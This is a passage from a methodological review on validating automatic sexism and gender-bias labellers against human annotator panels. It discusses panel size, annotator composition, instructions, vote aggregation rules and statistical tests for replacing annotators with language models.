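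On a split comment, one of the three annotators also disagrees with the majority, so the models disagreed with it about as often as a panel member does, or somewhat more. The fitted distribution suggests that a new panel would reverse about a third of the split labels and 7% of the unanimous ones. By that estimate, a labeller that judged as well as a new panel of three would match the original panel on only about 84% of comments. GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted with examples, matched it on about 80%.

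The models erred in different directions. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 51–59% of comments that only one annotator had called sexist. AraBERT and MARBERT tended to miss comments that two annotators had called sexist, with error rates of 31–56%. Some of these errors would count as correct with a different panel. The comments that Bazaid and Zubiaga examined by hand included 19 derogatory generalisations about women that the majority had called "not sexist" and that models had misclassified. One annotator had called 14 of them sexist.

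The choice of annotators is a weaker explanation for the model's disagreement with unanimous votes. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 18–23% of the comments that nobody on the panel had called sexist, but a new panel would probably reverse only about 6% of those labels.

A researcher could save money by adding annotators only where the vote is likely to be close, but none of the tested models reliably identified those comments in advance. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 ranks every split comment above every unanimous one, the best model scored 0.67, and a simple model based on the words in each comment scored about 0.6. For now, the votes themselves are a better guide. A researcher could, for example, send every comment with a two-to-one vote to two more annotators.

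### Adding annotators

Larger panels are less often unanimous. In the online-hate data that Salminen and colleagues studied, the share of items with full agreement fell from 28.4% with three raters to 19.5% with nine. Nine raters choosing between two labels at random would all agree on only 0.4% of items, so roughly a fifth of the items were clear to everyone. With three raters, such items are hard to tell apart from chance agreement.

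The two percentages also show that the choice of raters matters. If the three raters were among the nine and judged the same items, an average trio from the nine must have agreed on at least 33% of items, because every trio agrees on the 19.5% that were unanimous and one trio in six agrees even when the nine split five to four. The trio that agreed on 28.4% was therefore more divided than average.

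Salminen and colleagues also report that agreement was highest with ten raters. This cannot refer to full agreement on the same items, because adding a rater never makes a split vote unanimous. It may refer to one of their other agreement measures.

Chance also affects a small panel's agreement score. Chulvi, Fontanella and colleagues, in *Social or Individual Disagreement?*, had 76 first-year psychology students label 210 Spanish jokes from Twitter as sexist or not. The researchers had chosen jokes that expressed prejudice against women, and 81% of the students' answers were "sexist". They then drew 10,000 random panels of each size from three to 45 and calculated each panel's agreement using Gwet's AC1. Scores varied widely among small panels and less among larger ones. The variation shrank more slowly from about 12 annotators, the point at which the researchers say agreement stabilises.

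The simulation cannot establish their conclusion that adding people beyond this point produces no more disagreement, and that disagreement about sexism is therefore social and not individual. AC1 is based on agreement between pairs, and the average pair in a random panel agrees equally often whether the panel has three members or 45. Average disagreement would therefore have stayed almost level from the start in any group of people. It was the variation between panels that levelled off at about 12 members.

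Twelve is also not a natural threshold. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the first few extra annotators help most. A common way to find the bend in such a curve is to take the point farthest from a straight line between its ends, so the result depends on where the curve ends. For a square-root curve running from three to 45 annotators, the bend is at about 13, close to the published result. If the curve ran to 200, the bend would be at about 34.

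Chulvi and colleagues also simulated how many students a panel needs to reflect the whole group's mix of attitudes and labelling habits, and usually found 10 to 12. They again chose the size at which the curve bends, so this figure too marks where adding students starts to help less, not the minimum panel size. Still, enlarging a panel from three to 12 would roughly halve the uncertainty in its agreement score.

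### More sentences or more annotators

A researcher with money for 1,000 judgments could have one person judge each of 1,000 sentences or ten people judge each of 100. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology simulated this choice in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). They fitted probability models to five sets of human labels and used the models to generate as many artificial ratings as they needed.

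Each simulated test compares two labellers with human raters. Labeller A's answers follow the same distribution as the human ones, while labeller B's have some noise added, so A is better by design. The researchers varied the total number of ratings (N items times K raters per item) from 100 to 50,000 and looked for the smallest total at which a significance test detected that A was better (p-value below 0.05).

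The number of ratings needed depended on how the labellers were scored. Accuracy is how often a labeller's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer. Total variation measures how far the labeller's distribution of answers is from the raters' distribution, so it distinguishes a 60–40 split from a 90–10 split even though both have the same majority. For one level of noise, the table gives the smallest total number of ratings that was sufficient and the number of raters per item that worked best at that total.

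| Human labels behind the simulation | Accuracy: total ratings (raters per item) | Total variation: total ratings (raters per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job tweets, job changes | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

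Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual panel of one, three or five raters per item is often too small, and that capturing the range of human opinion often takes more than ten. But if the aim is to see whether a model matches the majority vote, they write that adding items helps more than adding raters.

Other simulations based on the toxicity data show how strong the second effect can be. Each simulated test used 2,500 ratings. A had the higher accuracy in 86% of tests when one person rated each of 2,500 comments, in 70% when five people rated each of 500 comments, and in 48% when 50 people rated each of 50 comments.

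Part of this fall comes from the simulation's design. Both labellers also answer each item K times and take a majority vote, which removes much of B's noise and, as Pandita and colleagues note, lets B catch up. An automatic gender-bias labeller usually gives a single answer, so its errors would remain.

The advice to add sentences still holds for single answers if annotators' errors are independent of one another and of the labellers' errors. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, 1,000 sentences with one annotator each distinguish two labellers about as well as 574 sentences with three annotators each or 461 with five. The one-annotator design takes 1,000 judgments, compared with 1,722 for three annotators and about 2,300 for five.

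Single annotators are much worse for estimating a labeller's accuracy. A labeller that is right on 90% of sentences would match one such annotator on 74%, a majority of three on 82% and a majority of five on 85%. A researcher choosing between labellers should therefore spend most of the budget on sentences, while one publishing an accuracy figure also needs more annotators or a correction for their errors.

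The table's right-hand column needs more caution. At 120 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover only eight comments, and 250 ratings at 240 raters per item cover one tweet. So few items can be enough in the simulation because B's noise affects all kinds of items. Real labellers have particular weaknesses, such as GPT-5.6 Terra's tendency to flag religious advice on modesty, and eight comments could easily include no such advice. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore other kinds of noise. They also have not tested their recommendations on newly collected labels, because collecting enough would cost more than their laboratory can afford.

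In a companion study of ratings on a numerical scale, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) compared labellers by how far their average rating for each item was from the human average. Even with 1,000 items, this comparison needed at least 25 raters per item to reach significance. Two of the data sets they used, one on toxicity and one on offensive tweets, have only five raters per item. When they instead counted the items on which each labeller came closer to the human average, extra items helped more than extra raters. The result seems to depend less on the subject of the labels than on whether the score reduces each item to a single verdict.

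### The same people on every sentence

Those simulations treat every rating as if it came from a different person. In most gender-bias checks, a few people judge all the sentences, so one strict annotator lowers the confirmation rate throughout the sample, and adding sentences does not average this out.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, therefore repeated the exercise while keeping track of who gave each rating. They drew repeatedly from real ratings instead of generating them from a fitted distribution. One data set suited this especially well because the same 123 people had rated all 350 of its chatbot conversations. They could draw one set of people and use their ratings on every sampled conversation, or draw new people for each conversation.

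With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when different people rated each conversation and 0.045 when the same people rated them all. For a smaller difference between the labellers, 25,000 ratings were enough to detect it with new people for each conversation, but 50,000 were too few with the same people throughout.

The toxicity data had a more common structure, in which the same raters judged a batch of 20 comments. When the batches were ignored, 500 ratings were enough to detect the difference in accuracy, but 2,500 were needed when whole batches were drawn with their raters. One rater per comment still worked best, so the advice to add comments still held for these data.

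The preference for more sentences over more annotators did not hold for every data set. The smallest sufficient total for accuracy came with 40 raters per item for the chatbot conversations and 100 for the offensiveness data from 21 countries. In the earlier simulations, the best numbers of raters per item for these data sets had been one and two, respectively. A researcher whose annotators differ as much as those in EXIST should therefore not rely on this preference.

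In the EXIST data, the rate at which individual annotators answer "sexist" has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, or perhaps 14 after allowing for differences between the batches of tweets. The average vote share of a four-person panel would therefore vary between panels with a standard deviation of about seven points, however many tweets each panel judged. The standard error from sampling 100 sentences is at most five points, and it shrinks with a larger sample.

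Spreading the same number of votes over more people reduces the variation due to the choice of annotators. If forty people each judge ten sentences, instead of four people judging 100 each, the total is still 400 votes, but this variation falls from about seven points to about two. However, the researcher would have to train ten times as many annotators and would learn much less about how strict each one is.

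## Who the annotators are, what they are told and which votes count

In *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) gave the same 200 social media posts to two panels of annotators. They were preparing to label 20,000 posts from Reddit and from Gab, a social network with many far-right users, for a data set called EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism). By their reference labels, 57 of the 200 posts were sexist. One panel consisted of 176 crowdworkers, seven of whom judged each post. The other consisted of 19 women whom the researchers had recruited and trained.

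The crowdworkers' majority label was right on 96% of the sexist posts but only 4% of the others. The trained women's majority label was right on 96% of all 200 posts.

The crowdworkers labelled almost every post sexist. The percentages imply that they were right on about 55 of the 57 sexist posts but only about six of the other 143, or 31% of all 200 posts. A program that labelled no posts sexist would have been right on 72%. If the check had included only the sexist posts, the crowdworkers would have scored 96%.

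A panel like this would confirm about 96% of an automatic labeller's flags regardless of the labeller's precision. Seven people who ignored the posts and answered "sexist" 79% of the time would produce much the same majority labels. The crowdworkers also had trouble identifying what was sexist about the sexist posts. When they sorted the 57 posts into four categories, their majority was right on 28%, little better than guessing, compared with 84% for the trained women.

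The experiment does not show why the women did so much better. They had training and earlier experience of labelling hate speech, and each post received 19 of their votes instead of seven. The 200 posts also seem to have been the women's hiring test, in which case their 96% is partly a result of selection. The crowd's 4% is still alarming, but crediting the whole difference to the annotators' gender would be a mistake.

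### Attitudes and gender

Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues had 43 crowdworkers in the United Kingdom relabel 1,600 posts for *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024). Three quarters of the posts came from EDOS and the rest from a data set on misogyny. Each post received up to 23 votes. Even in this larger crowd, agreement was barely above chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.02.

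Their majority labels matched the original ones on 70.8% of posts, whereas labelling every post harmless would have matched 78%. The published totals imply that the new majority flagged about 55% of the posts that the original annotators had flagged and 25% of the rest. The crowd that Kirk and colleagues tried had failed differently, by flagging nearly everything.

Detecting a weak signal in such data takes many more than four votes. If alpha is 0.02, a standard formula for the reliability of averages, nα / (1 + (n − 1)α), gives a correlation of about 0.32 between the vote shares of two panels of 23, and about 0.08 for two panels of four.

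The change of panel also lowered the measured performance of an automatic labeller, the language model Flan-T5. Its F1 score, averaged over the two labels, was 61.4 against the original labels and 57.6 against the new majority labels for the same posts.

Jiang and colleagues also used questionnaires to measure three of the crowdworkers' attitudes. Right-wing authoritarianism includes a preference for tradition, social dominance orientation is the view that some groups should rank above others, and hostile neosexism includes the belief that feminist reforms treat men unfairly. Crowdworkers with high authoritarianism scores were more likely than those with moderate scores to label posts sexist, while those with high scores on either of the other two scales were less likely to.

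The estimated effects are large but imprecise. If an annotator with moderate scores labelled half of a set of posts sexist, Jiang and colleagues estimate that an otherwise similar annotator with high neosexism would label about 18% of them sexist (95% interval 6% to 41%), and one with high authoritarianism 93% (67% to 99%). Yet people with very high authoritarianism did not differ significantly from those with moderate scores, and they leave the explanation to future work. The analysis covers 42 people who labelled unequal numbers of posts, and their agreement was so low (an alpha of 0.02) that some of them may simply have been careless.

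Men in this study were somewhat more likely than women to call a post sexist, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for testing several factors. *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, by Biester, Sharma and colleagues, also found little effect of gender. It compared men's and women's ratings of emotions in headlines, the similarity of words, the sentiment of texts, and whether a text's author believed a given statement. The only significant difference in 11 comparisons was that men chose moderate sentiment ratings, such as "somewhat positive", more often than women. Neither gender's labels agreed more closely with the combined ratings.

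None of the four tasks involved sexism, and Biester and colleagues warn against generalizing from them. They expect identity to matter more when a text attacks a group some annotators belong to. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, found evidence of this when they gave the same online comments to African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters who belonged to neither group. Many of the comments mentioned these groups, and the raters' identity had a statistically significant effect on how they labelled toxicity related to identity.

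For sexism itself, the best estimate comes from Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*. They estimated that annotators' gender, age, ethnicity, education and region together explained about 8% of the variation in labels for the English and Spanish tweets from the EXIST competition, and that the content of the tweets mattered far more. This average could still hide a large gap between women and men on a few types of sentence, such as patronizing compliments.

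### Two women and two men

Some researchers, including Xu and Wang, recruit two women and two men, which prevents a single-gender panel. If they drew four people at random from an evenly mixed group, one panel in eight would be all women or all men.

The benefit can be substantial for sentences that women and men judge differently. Suppose 80% of women and 40% of men would call a compliment biased. If at least three of four annotators must agree to confirm the bias label, a panel of four women would confirm it 82% of the time, a panel of four men 18%, and a panel of two women and two men 46%.

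But the voting rule limits what this balance achieves. If both women call the compliment biased and both men do not, the vote is tied and the rule labels it unbiased. A "biased" label therefore needs at least one vote from each pair. If a researcher included women because they might notice something that men miss, those observations would be lost unless ties were reported separately. Similarly, Bazaid and Zubiaga required at least one woman in each group of three, but two men can outvote one woman.

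Four annotators are also too few to show whether gender made a difference. Even if it made no difference, the two strictest annotators would be of the same gender one time in three. Biester and colleagues had the same problem with the headlines, which three women and three men rated. The men appeared to give more ratings of zero for emotion, but one or two unusual annotators could have produced the whole pattern.

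A panel of two women and two men may also share the same age group, education and politics, or be unusually strict. Mohammadi and colleagues sorted the EXIST annotators into strict and lenient groups by their labelling habits rather than by gender or age. A researcher with a panel of four can at least publish how often each member answered "biased".

Kirk and colleagues hired only women because they wanted people from the group that sexism harms to take part in labelling it. This is a reasonable aim, but hiring only women doesn't make the panel representative of women. Of the 12 annotators who answered a survey about themselves, 11 were 30 or younger and 11 had a university degree.

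### Personal opinions and detailed guidelines

A panel's instructions can change its answers as much as its membership can. Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They asked the first group, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" They asked the second group whether each post met the criteria for hate speech and gave them detailed guidelines. They asked the third group the same question as the second but gave them only a short definition.

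| Instructions | Average agreement between two annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People who received the short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their own opinions, and the posts that divided annotators did not differ systematically between the two groups. Röttger and colleagues conclude that annotators with few instructions tend to fall back on their own views. If a gender-bias check provides a one-sentence definition, the researcher may therefore believe that the panel is applying a common standard when its members are mostly reporting their opinions.

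At the agreement rates in the table, a panel of four could tie on as many as 39% of posts if its members give their personal opinions, but on no more than 9% if they have detailed guidelines.

High agreement means something different in each case. When annotators follow detailed guidelines, it suggests that they understood the rules and that the rules covered most of the posts. For readers who accept the guidelines, it is also some evidence that the labels are good. But if the guidelines classed every compliment to a woman as sexist, annotators could reach a kappa of 0.78 while applying a definition that few readers share.

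When annotators give their personal opinions, high agreement suggests that the posts are clear-cut or that the annotators think alike. Low agreement may reflect the differences of opinion that the researcher set out to record. But careless answers also lower agreement, and Röttger and colleagues note that researchers cannot use agreement scores to tell carelessness from differences of opinion. A researcher therefore needs another way to detect carelessness, such as asking annotators to judge some posts twice.

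A researcher who uses detailed guidelines to get high agreement should therefore not describe the result as what readers think. The experiment was on hate speech, so its exact figures may not hold for gender bias, but there is no clear reason to expect a short definition to work better there.

### Seeing the labeller's answer

In *DyMT-ESB*, Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) asked annotators about the same labels before and after showing them the automatic labeller's reasoning. The study tests language models in conversations built around stereotypes, such as "Women are emotional," and gender is one of its six categories. The labeller, GPT-4o mini, decided whether each reply was biased and gave a short reason.

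Three of the paper's authors first judged 125 replies independently, using the same guidelines as the model. Their majority label matched the model's on 79% of replies. Cohen's kappa was only 0.31, because most replies belonged to one class and chance alone would have produced about 70% agreement.

In a second round, the annotators reviewed only the replies on which they had disagreed with the model. This time they saw the model's label and reason, and each decided whether the label was acceptable. Counting accepted labels as matches raised agreement from 79% to 97%, and kappa to 0.91. The number of replies on which the majority differed from the model fell from roughly 26 to about four.

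Hida and colleagues use the second figure only to understand the disputed cases, and they state that it does not measure independent agreement. The annotators had read the model's argument before answering. They also answered an easier question, since someone who considers a reply borderline may find both "biased" and "not biased" acceptable. And because they reviewed only disagreements, the figure could rise but not fall. They never saw a good argument against the labels on which they and the model had agreed, though some of those labels might also have changed.

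The annotators' agreement with one another also rose, from 74% to 83%. This is a weaker reason than usual to trust the labels, because the rise came at least partly from all three annotators reading the same explanation.

The second round was still useful because it suggests that many of the disputes involved replies that reasonable people could label either way, rather than obvious mistakes by the model. But a validation should report the 79% figure, together with its kappa.

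Annotators may not notice how much a suggestion has influenced them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, people who saw a language model's suggestions changed their labels and generally felt more confident in their answers. They did not work faster, and they failed simple comprehension questions about as often as people who saw no suggestions. Checking their confidence or comprehension would therefore not have revealed the suggestions' effect on their labels.

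### Majority, expert and minority votes

Researchers also have to choose how to combine the votes. For the full EDOS data set, Kirk and colleagues had three of their trained annotators judge each post. They kept the label if all three agreed, and an expert chose it if they didn't. The experts were two of the paper's authors and two of the most experienced annotators.

*Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard, 2024) compared these final labels with those from a simple majority vote and a minority vote, which gives each post the label that the fewest annotators chose. When all annotators agreed on a post, all three methods gave it the same label.

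The majority label matched the final one on 96.6% of posts, and the minority label did so on 85.1%. These figures imply that the annotators were unanimous on about 82% of posts. The experts decided the other 18% and overruled the majority on slightly less than a fifth of those. Their decisions changed about 3% of all labels, or roughly 670 of 20,000, but the share of posts labelled sexist fell only from 24.4% by majority vote to 24.3% after expert review. The experts therefore mattered more for labelling particular posts than for estimating how common sexism is.

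They also mattered more for identifying the type of sexism. In a comparison of 11 types, the majority and final labels matched on only 84% of posts. Backhanded compliments made up 0.7% of posts by majority vote, 1.35% after expert review and 3.4% by minority vote. Pandya and colleagues take such differences as a sign that majorities overlook subtle sexism. The expert figure supports this, at least for backhanded compliments. The minority figure is much weaker evidence, because under a minority vote a single annotator who clicks the wrong type can determine the label, which makes almost any rare label look more common.

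In *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, Dutta and Banducci (2025) wanted to distinguish sexist tweets about British women politicians from anti-sexist ones, which often quote or echo the language they oppose. Nine experts in gender studies labelled 510 tweets as sexist, anti-sexist or neither, with three experts per tweet. Dutta and Banducci used the least common vote as the final label because they regarded disagreement as a source of insight and did not want to discard less common readings.

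Their formula selects the label with the fewest votes. Taken literally, it would often select a label that nobody chose, so it makes sense only if restricted to labels with at least one vote. They also gave priority to "sexist" in three-way ties, but this rule was never needed because no tweet received both a sexist and an anti-sexist vote.

A more serious problem is that an additional vote for "sexist" can make the final label "not sexist". If one of three annotators calls a tweet sexist and the other two choose "neither", the tweet counts as sexist, which protects the judgment of the most sensitive reader. But if a second annotator agrees with the first, "neither" becomes the minority vote and the tweet counts as not sexist.

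A researcher who wants to catch everything that anyone finds sexist should instead count a sentence as biased if at least one annotator says so. The table compares the rules for three independent annotators, each with 80% sensitivity and specificity, and assumes that the expert is right 95% of the time.

| Rule | Biased sentences labelled biased | Unbiased sentences labelled biased |
|---|---|---|
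| Majority vote | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| Expert decides split votes | 96.8% | 3.2% |
| At least one vote for "biased" | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Minority vote | 60.8% | 39.2% |

With these annotators, the minority vote does worse on both rates than a single annotator, whose rates would be 80% and 20%. The one-vote rule misses almost no biased sentences but flags nearly half of the unbiased ones, so it suits first screening better than validation.

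Expert review looks best only because of the assumed 95%. If the question is what ordinary readers perceive, there is no reason to think an expert's opinion is more correct than theirs. Even when guidelines define the answer, an expert who helped write them may overlook the same things when applying them.

Minority votes also affected models trained on the labels. Pandya and colleagues used a second data set of tweets, of which 31% were sexist by majority vote and 34% by minority vote. The gap was wider in the models' output. The language model BERT labelled 31% of tweets sexist after training on the majority labels and 43% after training on the minority labels. For RoBERTa, a similar model, the figures were 28% and 49%. BERT also reproduced the minority labels less well than the majority ones, with F1 scores of 69 and 83, as one would expect if the minority labels were less consistent.

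### One label or all the votes

A single label is practical because many decisions have only two outcomes. A website has to leave a comment up or take it down, and a researcher who reports precision has to count each flag as right or wrong. Röttger and colleagues add that detailed guidelines make the standard behind the label public, so people who disagree with it can challenge it. Combining votes also removes some mistakes that would otherwise look like differences of opinion.

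The main objection to majority voting is that the outvoted annotator may have a good reason. Pandya and colleagues had an expert examine 100 disputed posts from each of their two data sets. The expert judged the minority label to be a valid point of view in 76% of the EDOS posts and 69% of the posts from the second data set, and attributed the rest to mistakes or inattention. Many of the valid disputes in the second data set concerned compliments, including one that compared women to delicate flowers. An annotator who finds such a compliment condescending is likely to be outvoted if most people think it is simply kind.

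These percentages probably overstate how often the majority's yes-or-no answer is questionable. The expert counted a label as valid if it had a reasonable explanation, and the majority's label may well have met that low standard too. In EDOS, most valid disputes arose because a post fitted several of the 11 types of sexism, so the annotators could still have agreed that it was sexist. The language model GPT-3.5 matched the expert's verdicts 87% of the time, but it was prompted to give an explanation only if the label was valid, which may have made it more likely to find one.

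Guidelines do not remove the objection either. Röttger and colleagues point out that someone has to choose which view the guidelines express, and that this choice can exclude marginalized people before anyone votes. The case for one label is therefore stronger when researchers need to enforce or test a stated policy than when they want to learn how readers perceive a sentence.

Researchers can also publish one label with the votes that produced it. *Bilingual Sexism Classification* (2024) describes the EXIST data, which include all six annotators' answers for every tweet and each annotator's gender, age, country, education and ethnicity. EDOS includes an identifier for each annotator. Others can then apply a different voting rule or check whether one person's answers determined the result.

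Two versions of the invented check show what vote counts add to the confirmation rate, which is 82% in both. In each version, four annotators vote on 100 flagged sentences. They confirm 82, tie on 11, give five a single "biased" vote and give two none. In the first version, the votes are unanimous for 50 of the 82 confirmed sentences, and a randomly chosen annotator would agree with the labeller on 81% of the 100 sentences. In the second, only 20 of the confirmed sentences have unanimous votes, and this agreement falls to 73%.

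## Statistical tests for letting a model replace an annotator

Once an automatic labeller has done well in a check, a researcher may want to use it to label more sentences without human annotators. The usual evidence for doing so is how often it matches the majority label. But no single accuracy threshold suits every task, because individual annotators also disagree with the majority label, far more often on some tasks than on others.

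### What accuracy against a majority label can reach

Suppose three annotators judge sentences independently, and each labels 80% of both biased and unbiased sentences correctly. Their majority label is right on 89.6% of sentences. A fourth, equally accurate annotator would agree with that label on about 74% of sentences (0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104). The table compares this with an easier task, on which each annotator is right 95% of the time.

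| | Annotators right 80% of the time | Annotators right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree with each other | 68% | 91% |
| A fourth annotator matches the majority label | 74% | 94% |
| A labeller that is always right matches the majority label | 90% | 99% |

A model that matched the majority label on 82% of sentences would do better than a fourth annotator on the harder task and much worse than one on the easier task. Even a perfect labeller would score only 90% on the harder task, because it would disagree with the majority wherever the majority was wrong.

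The fourth annotator matches the majority label more often than two annotators match each other, because a majority label is less noisy than one person's label. A model can therefore agree with a panel's majority more often than the panel's members agree with each other, without being better than any of them. This may partly explain why Claude agreed more with the resolved labels in the British Parliament study than the two annotators agreed with each other.

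### Leaving out one annotator at a time

A fairer comparison measures the model and one annotator against the same votes, all cast by the other annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses this idea in a test designed for panels whose members judge many of the same items.

For each sentence, the researcher leaves out one annotator and counts how many of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the model and how many gave the same label as the left-out annotator. Whichever has more matches wins the sentence, and equal counts are a tie. With three annotators and two labels, most sentences are ties, because a win requires the model and the left-out annotator to disagree and the other two annotators to agree.

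Suppose the model does better than the annotator on 12 of 100 sentences, worse on eight and equally well on 80. The test counts ties for both sides, so the model does at least as well as the annotator on 92% of sentences, and the annotator does at least as well as the model on 88%. The test then subtracts a margin from the annotator's rate, because a model's labels are cheaper, and compares the two rates with a paired t-test.

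Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of roughly 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose work costs more.

With a margin of 0.1, the p-value in this example is about 0.001, so the model beats that annotator. Without a margin, it would be about 0.19, and the result would be inconclusive. The margin for experts is large enough that the model would beat the annotator even if it won 8 sentences and lost 12.

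The researcher repeats the comparison for every annotator and corrects the p-values for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, which means two of three or two of four. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators because, with two, leaving one out makes the reference a single person, whose quirks could decide the result. They find that 50 to 100 items are usually enough, though the 0.1 margin typically requires 100 to 150.

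They also prove that a model which always gives the panel's majority label never loses a comparison. The model ties when the left-out annotator voted with the majority, and otherwise wins because more of the remaining annotators chose its label than the left-out annotator's. A model that reproduces the panel's majority labels, including the mistaken ones, therefore gets the best possible score.

When one label is much more common than the other, a useless model can pass the test. Suppose 10% of sentences are biased and annotators are right on 90% of both kinds. A program that never flagged anything would win about 7% of comparisons and lose about 7%, so with a margin of 0.1 it would pass more often than not on 100 sentences. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to sentences with the rarer majority label. The test also needs sentences that the labeller did not flag. In the invented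 check, the labeller had marked all 100 sentences as biased, so the test could not distinguish it from a program that flags everything.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some prompt. None of the datasets concerned gender bias. The closest contained replies to questions from queer teenagers, which annotators rated on ten qualities. Every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the others. A model that passed on crude insults might fail on patronizing compliments, so a researcher interested in both should test the model on each separately.

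### Swapping one vote for the model's

In many crowdsourced checks, each person judges too few sentences to be compared with the model. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for such data, the AltRA-Test, which needs at least three human votes per item but no record of who cast them.

The researcher draws a random sample of sentences with replacement, as large as the original set, and picks three human votes for each. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha for these votes, replace one vote per sentence with the model's label, and calculate alpha again. They repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if alpha after the swap stays above a permitted minimum in at least 95% of the repetitions.

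By default, replacing one of three annotators with the model may increase disagreement, measured as 1 − alpha, by up to 10%. For example, alpha may fall from 0.50 to 0.45, or from 0.90 to 0.89. The replacement changes two of the three pairs of votes, so if the model uses each label about as often as people do, it may disagree with a typical annotator up to 15% more often than annotators disagree with one another. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's Arabic data, where an average pair of annotators disagreed on about 23% of comments, the limit would be about 26%.

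Omar and colleagues ran the test on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Under their default prompt, which had models reason before answering, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With each model's best prompt, the number rose to 95 (47%), though picking the best of several attempts makes passing by chance more likely. Results varied widely by dataset, from star ratings for restaurant reviews, where every model passed, to the persuasiveness of arguments, where none did.

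None of the 20 datasets is about sexism or gender bias. The nearest one rates the severity of hate speech, and no model passed on it. The best mixed panels had an alpha of 0.51, compared with 0.53 for people alone. That loss is within the permitted margin, but with 300 items the result was too uncertain for a model to pass. Some models did pass on the severity of abuse in conversations with chatbots, so even results on related subjects are a poor guide to gender bias.

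About 100 items were often enough. Models that passed with 300 items typically needed at least 111 to pass. This figure leaves out the models that failed, so it doesn't measure how often a test on 100 items gives the right answer. Simulations with four possible labels are more informative. With 100 items, the test accepted 88% of simulated models that were more accurate than the annotators and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

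The test needs more items when labels are yes-or-no. With two labels, it accepted only 82% of the better models even with 200 items, compared with at least 98% with four or more labels. A gender-bias check with 100 sentences could therefore easily reject a good model.

Three votes per item were usually enough. When Omar and colleagues compared panels of three and ten on six datasets with low agreement, 49 of 55 results were the same. In the other six results, the model failed with three votes and narrowly passed with ten.

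### What a pass means

The permitted loss grows with human disagreement, so the AltRA-Test becomes too easy to pass when annotators barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Hitti and colleagues' crowdworkers would not meet this threshold, and neither would the annotators who received only a short definition in Röttger and colleagues' study.

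The choice of test can also decide the result. On the datasets that suited both tests, they agreed in 68 of 94 cases. For irony, nine models passed the AltRA-Test and none passed the Alternative Annotator Test. For the safety of chatbot conversations, four passed the AltRA-Test and nine passed the Alternative Annotator Test. There is no known correct answer to check either test against in these cases, so researchers should choose a test and a margin before seeing the results.

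A model that passes labels much as the annotators do, so it may share their mistakes. If both the panel and the model overlook benevolent sexism, their agreement will count in the model's favour. Omar and colleagues found one dataset with independent correct labels, consisting of photographs of everyday objects and animals. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But labels for objects and animals are far less open to argument than labels for gender bias.

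A model can also pass while making one-sided errors. On the Moroccan comments, GPT-5.6 Terra disagreed with an average annotator about 20% of the time, less often than the annotators disagreed with one another. By a rough calculation, it would probably pass the AltRA-Test there. But it flagged about a fifth of the comments that nobody on the panel had called sexist, so a count of sexist comments based on its labels could be much too high.

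A model may also pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators with different views, and a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. They then tested real models on the chatbot conversations, separately for 13 groups of annotators defined by age, education, gender or race. Of the four models that had passed with everyone's votes combined, one passed in every group and the other three narrowly failed among Latinx annotators. All four passed among both women and men, which is some reassurance about gender for that task but not for judgments of sexism.

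### Correcting a count with a small human sample

A researcher who only wants to know how common gender bias is in a collection does not need a model that can replace an annotator. An imperfect model can label every sentence, and a small sample with human labels can correct the total. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this. In its simplest form, for a random sample from the whole collection,

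corrected share = share flagged in the collection + (missed − wrongly flagged) / sentences in the sample.

Suppose a model flags 20% of 100,000 comments as biased. A panel reads 500 comments drawn at random and finds 40 biased ones that the model missed and 15 that it wrongly flagged. The correction is (40 − 15)/500, or five percentage points, so the corrected share of biased comments is 25%. The 95% margin of error is about 2.9 points. With the panel's labels alone, the margin would be about 3.8 points, and the panel would have to read roughly 870 comments to reduce it to 2.9.

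The same calculation would raise the estimated share of sexist speeches in the British Parliament study by nine points, give or take about four.

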